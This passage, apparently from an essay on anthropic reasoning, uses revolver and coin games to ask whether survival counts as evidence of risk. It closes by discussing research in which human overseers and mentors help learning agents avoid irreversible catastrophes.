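Another objection uses two coins, each of which, as far as the agent knows, is equally likely to be fair or to land tails every time. The agent dies if both land heads together, so the initial risk is 1/16. Suppose only one coin lands heads on the first toss, and only the other does on the second. The agent has survived twice, but it now knows that both coins are fair, so the risk on the next toss is 1/4. This increase doesn't depend on death, although it looks like an anthropic shadow. If two heads instead opened a box containing a diamond, the chance of getting the diamond would also rise from 1/16 to 1/4.

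A more serious difficulty is that the comparison requires a time before the danger. Someone born in 1995 never waited to see how the Cold War would end. She can imagine a plan made in 1950, but it isn't obvious what probabilities the planner should start with, and choosing them reopens the dispute between SSA and SIA. This hardly matters for the Cold War, because she has no reason to think that the danger worked differently before she was born. But there was no earlier time at which anyone could have made a plan about the constants of physics, so the argument doesn't settle what to believe about them.

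Where a danger can be repeated, an experiment could replace the imagined plan. In *Non-poisonous cake*, you see that a coin has landed tails and then learn that heads would have put poison in the cake you had just eaten. The post argues that the poison shouldn't change what you infer about the coin, and suggests testing this by tossing the same coin again for each survivor. If every bias was equally likely at the start, two-thirds of the survivors will see tails again, as an ordinary Bayesian would predict.

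### Two rounds with a revolver

In the next game, only the agent has anything at stake. A revolver has one bullet and either two or six chambers, with equal probability, and the agent spins the cylinder before each shot at itself. The agent has to play the first round. If it survives, it can stop and receive 7, or play a second round and receive 10 if it survives that too. If it dies in either round, it receives 0.

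The chance of surviving one round is ½ × 1/2 + ½ × 5/6, or 2/3. The chance of surviving two is ½ × 1/4 + ½ × 25/36, or 17/36. Before the game, the two plans are therefore worth:

- stopping after one round: 2/3 × 7 = 4.67
- playing both rounds: 17/36 × 10 = 4.72

Playing both rounds is slightly better. If the agent survives the first round and updates on that, its probability that the revolver has six chambers rises from 1/2 to 5/8, and it estimates its chance of surviving another shot at 17/24. If it refuses to update, its estimate stays at 2/3. If it leaves its own death out of the calculation, it counts only the prize.

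| Survivor | Value of going on | If stopping pays 7 | If stopping pays 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on survival | 7.08 | Goes on | Stops |
| Refuses to update | 6.67 | Stops | Stops |
| Leaves out death | 10 | Goes on | Goes on |

The survivor who updates always agrees with the original plan. The agent has a 2/3 chance of surviving to make the choice, so at the start each option is worth 2/3 of what it is worth to a survivor. Because both options are scaled by the same factor, the better one stays the same.

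The survivor who refuses to update abandons a plan it made with the same information. Before the game, it would have paid up to 0.05 for a contract forcing it to play both rounds. After the first round, it would pay up to 0.33 to be released. If an outsider sold it both the contract and the release, it would be in the same position as if it had bought neither, but poorer. Reflection can expose this mistake, although the mistake changes the agent's choice only when stopping pays between 6.67 and 7.08.

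Leaving out death is a mistake that loses much more. If 3,600 agents play and stopping yields 9.9 each, the 2,400 who survive the first round can collect 23,760 in total by stopping. If they all continue, 700 more die and the rest collect 17,000 in total.

### Information that seems to come too late

Some people accept that survival is evidence but deny that a survivor can use it. Their example does not involve death. A player fires a six-chamber revolver at an antique vase without knowing how many chambers are loaded, and spins the cylinder before each shot. The player earns $1 each time the chamber is empty. The player can quit at any time and keep the vase, but a bullet destroys it and ends the game.

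Since every shot carries the same risk, the only sensible strategies are to quit at once or to keep firing until the vase breaks. Anyone still playing has found only empty chambers. These make the gun look safer, so the player never sees a reason to quit and learns that the gun is dangerous only when the vase breaks.

This is right about the vase game, but it shows only that the player's strategy won't change. The player's confidence can still rise, and someone who didn't choose to start playing can act on it. Suppose the revolver has either one bullet or five, equally likely, and the vase is worth $3. Firing until the vase breaks earns $5 on average with one bullet and 20 cents with five, which averages $2.60, so the player should quit. But suppose somebody forces the player to fire once, and the chamber is empty. The probability that there is only one bullet rises to 5/6, and going on is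 now worth $4.20. Humanity is in a similar position with natural hazards, because it didn't choose to face them for its first 200,000 years.

Survival can also be useful evidence when the danger may grow. If there is an even chance that someone adds a bullet after each round, a player who ignores their own survival will expect the cylinder to fill up and will quit too early. Lasting several rounds is some evidence that the cylinder is filling more slowly than the player would otherwise expect.

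In the two-round revolver game, the agent already accounts for surviving the first round when it makes its plan, before playing. It can reach the second round only by surviving the first, so the plan needs only one instruction for the second round. To choose that instruction, the agent has to weight each kind of revolver by the chance of surviving a round with it, and this weighting is the update on survival. Without it, the agent would plan to stop after surviving the first round.

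Someone who already knows the risk exactly learns nothing about it from surviving. Dynomight imagines a dinner at which each guest has to play Russian roulette once and may then take a bet that wins $40 if the revolver is safe and loses $60 if it isn't. If every revolver is either full or empty, a guest who survives knows that hers is empty and should accept. If she already knows that every revolver is half full, she should refuse. Most real dangers lie between these cases. Someone who puts the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year should lower that estimate after 62 years without one, to 0.64% if the estimate was very uncertain but only to 0.99% if it was firm.

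Near misses make the case for ignoring survival more attractive. Suppose that three of the six chambers are always loaded, but some of the cartridges are blanks, which make a harmless bang. Either all the cartridges are blanks or, on average, half are, with equal probability. A player has survived twelve shots and heard four bangs. Players who survive twelve shots hear six bangs on average if all the cartridges are blanks and four if half are. If the player takes survival for granted, four bangs therefore favour half blanks by about 2 to 1. Over a long enough game, this method leads every surviving player to the right answer in either case.

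An ordinary Bayesian also considers that a player with half blanks had only a 3% chance of lasting twelve shots, and ends up favouring all blanks by 16 to 1. If 10,000 people play each kind of game, about 1,210 players with all blanks and 76 with half blanks will still be playing after twelve shots and exactly four bangs. A planner who had to choose one estimate for all these remaining players would choose the Bayesian's. The other method does better only for the 76, who can't tell that they have half blanks.

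### A plan that leaves out death

Comparing plans made before and after surviving reveals the error of a survivor who refuses to update, because that survivor treats survival differently at the two times. The comparison finds no inconsistency in an agent that ignores its own death both times. If stopping is worth 9.9, this agent values one round at 9.9 and two rounds at 10 before the game begins, and later does what it planned. O'Brien's premise that a rational agent should consider only its living successors is consistent in the same way. Only survivors can look back on the plan, and they have no reason to regret it.

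An agent can also consistently hold any of several preferences in puzzles where nobody dies. Armstrong discusses Sleeping Beauty, whom an experimenter wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Suppose that each time she wakes she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She should pay up to 67 cents if she wants to maximize her total profit over all her awakenings, but no more than 50 cents if she wants to maximize her average profit per awakening. She could commit to either policy beforehand and never want to change it.

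Similarly, an unusual preference can look like a mistake about evidence. *No Anthropic Evidence* describes a game in which the player's only goal is to survive. A hidden coin toss decides whether a gun is loaded. The player then tosses another coin until it lands tails, which triggers the gun. If the gun is loaded, the player dies. Otherwise, the game ends safely. The player can quit at any time, but quitting carries a 75% risk of death.

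After 1,000 heads in a row, the chance that the gun is loaded is still 1/2, so playing on is safer than quitting. The player may suspect that the gun is loaded, but the heads are no evidence of that, just as the collider's breakdown was no evidence that the collider was deadly.

A commenter on the post points out that this answer depends on what the player values. Suppose that many worlds is true and the hidden coin lands the same way on every branch, like a law of physics, while quantum events decide everything else. To keep the numbers manageable, let the run be ten heads instead of 1,000. The player chooses a policy before the game, and the table shows the weight of the branches on which she survives:

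| Policy | Gun loaded | Gun not loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Always play on | 0 | 1 |
| Quit after ten heads | 1/4,096 | 4,093/4,096 |

If she values survival in proportion to branch weight, playing on is slightly better. But if she cares above all that some version of her survives in some branch, she should plan to quit, because quitting guarantees a survivor and playing on gives only an even chance of one. She will then act as if ten heads were evidence of a loaded gun, though she still thinks the odds are even. She hasn't made an error, so comparing her plan with her later choice won't reveal one.

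An agent that leaves out its own death won't change its mind through experience either. It predicts that it will find itself alive, and whenever it is able to check, the prediction is right, because only other people can find out when it fails. AIXI's estimate of its risk of death also only falls as it survives, but AIXI from the start allowed for the possibility that it would die.

Suppose such an agent knows that the device will kill it with probability 1/2 at the next use, and that its friend will be paid according to the accuracy of the probability it states. The friend receives $500 on average if the agent states 0, and $750 if it states 1/2. An agent that cares about the friend even on branches where it is dead therefore has a reason to state 1/2. If it still gambles with its own life afterwards, the cause is its preferences and not a false belief about the device. An agent that cares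 about nothing that happens after its death has no such reason to be accurate.

### Evidence and rules from outside

Other people's records can correct a mistake that an agent would never discover by surviving. Suppose that 99% of the revolvers in the two-round game have two chambers, but every player starts out thinking that half do. A survivor will value continuing at 7.08 when it is worth only 5.06. A longer game wouldn't help, because each survived round would make the player more confident of having six chambers. A bystander who watched 3,600 players would see about 1,790 die in the first round, instead of the 1,200 the players expect. If she published her records, later players would know to stop after one round.

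An agent can't safely collect this evidence by trying everything itself. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves, under a mild assumption, that an agent guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible in any environment has to keep trying everything. Every conceivable event will therefore either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or becomes unable to, which the paper counts as being incapacitated.

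An outside overseer can step in before an agent takes a fatal action. In *Trial without Error* (2017), researchers trained programs to play Atari games and treated certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A human overseer blocked dangerous actions. The overseer had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and know an action that would avert it, but didn't have to be good at the game. This method works only for catastrophes that an agent can still avoid at the last moment.

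Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Their agent never observes how risky its actions were, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. They judge it by its regret:

regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe

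Each chance is for the whole period, so it is the product of the chances at every step. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, the agent's regret and the rate at which it asks for help both shrink towards zero as the period gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments that the agent's own actions can change permanently, with no resets.

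A mentor can help even an agent that would leave its own death out of its calculations, if the agent follows the mentor's advice instead of its own valuation. In the two-round game, an outside rule could require survivors to stop whenever stopping yields more than 7.08, but whoever sets the rule has to include the deaths when calculating that threshold. Regret compares the agent only with its mentor, so an agent that learned from a reckless mentor could have no regret and still be very likely to die.
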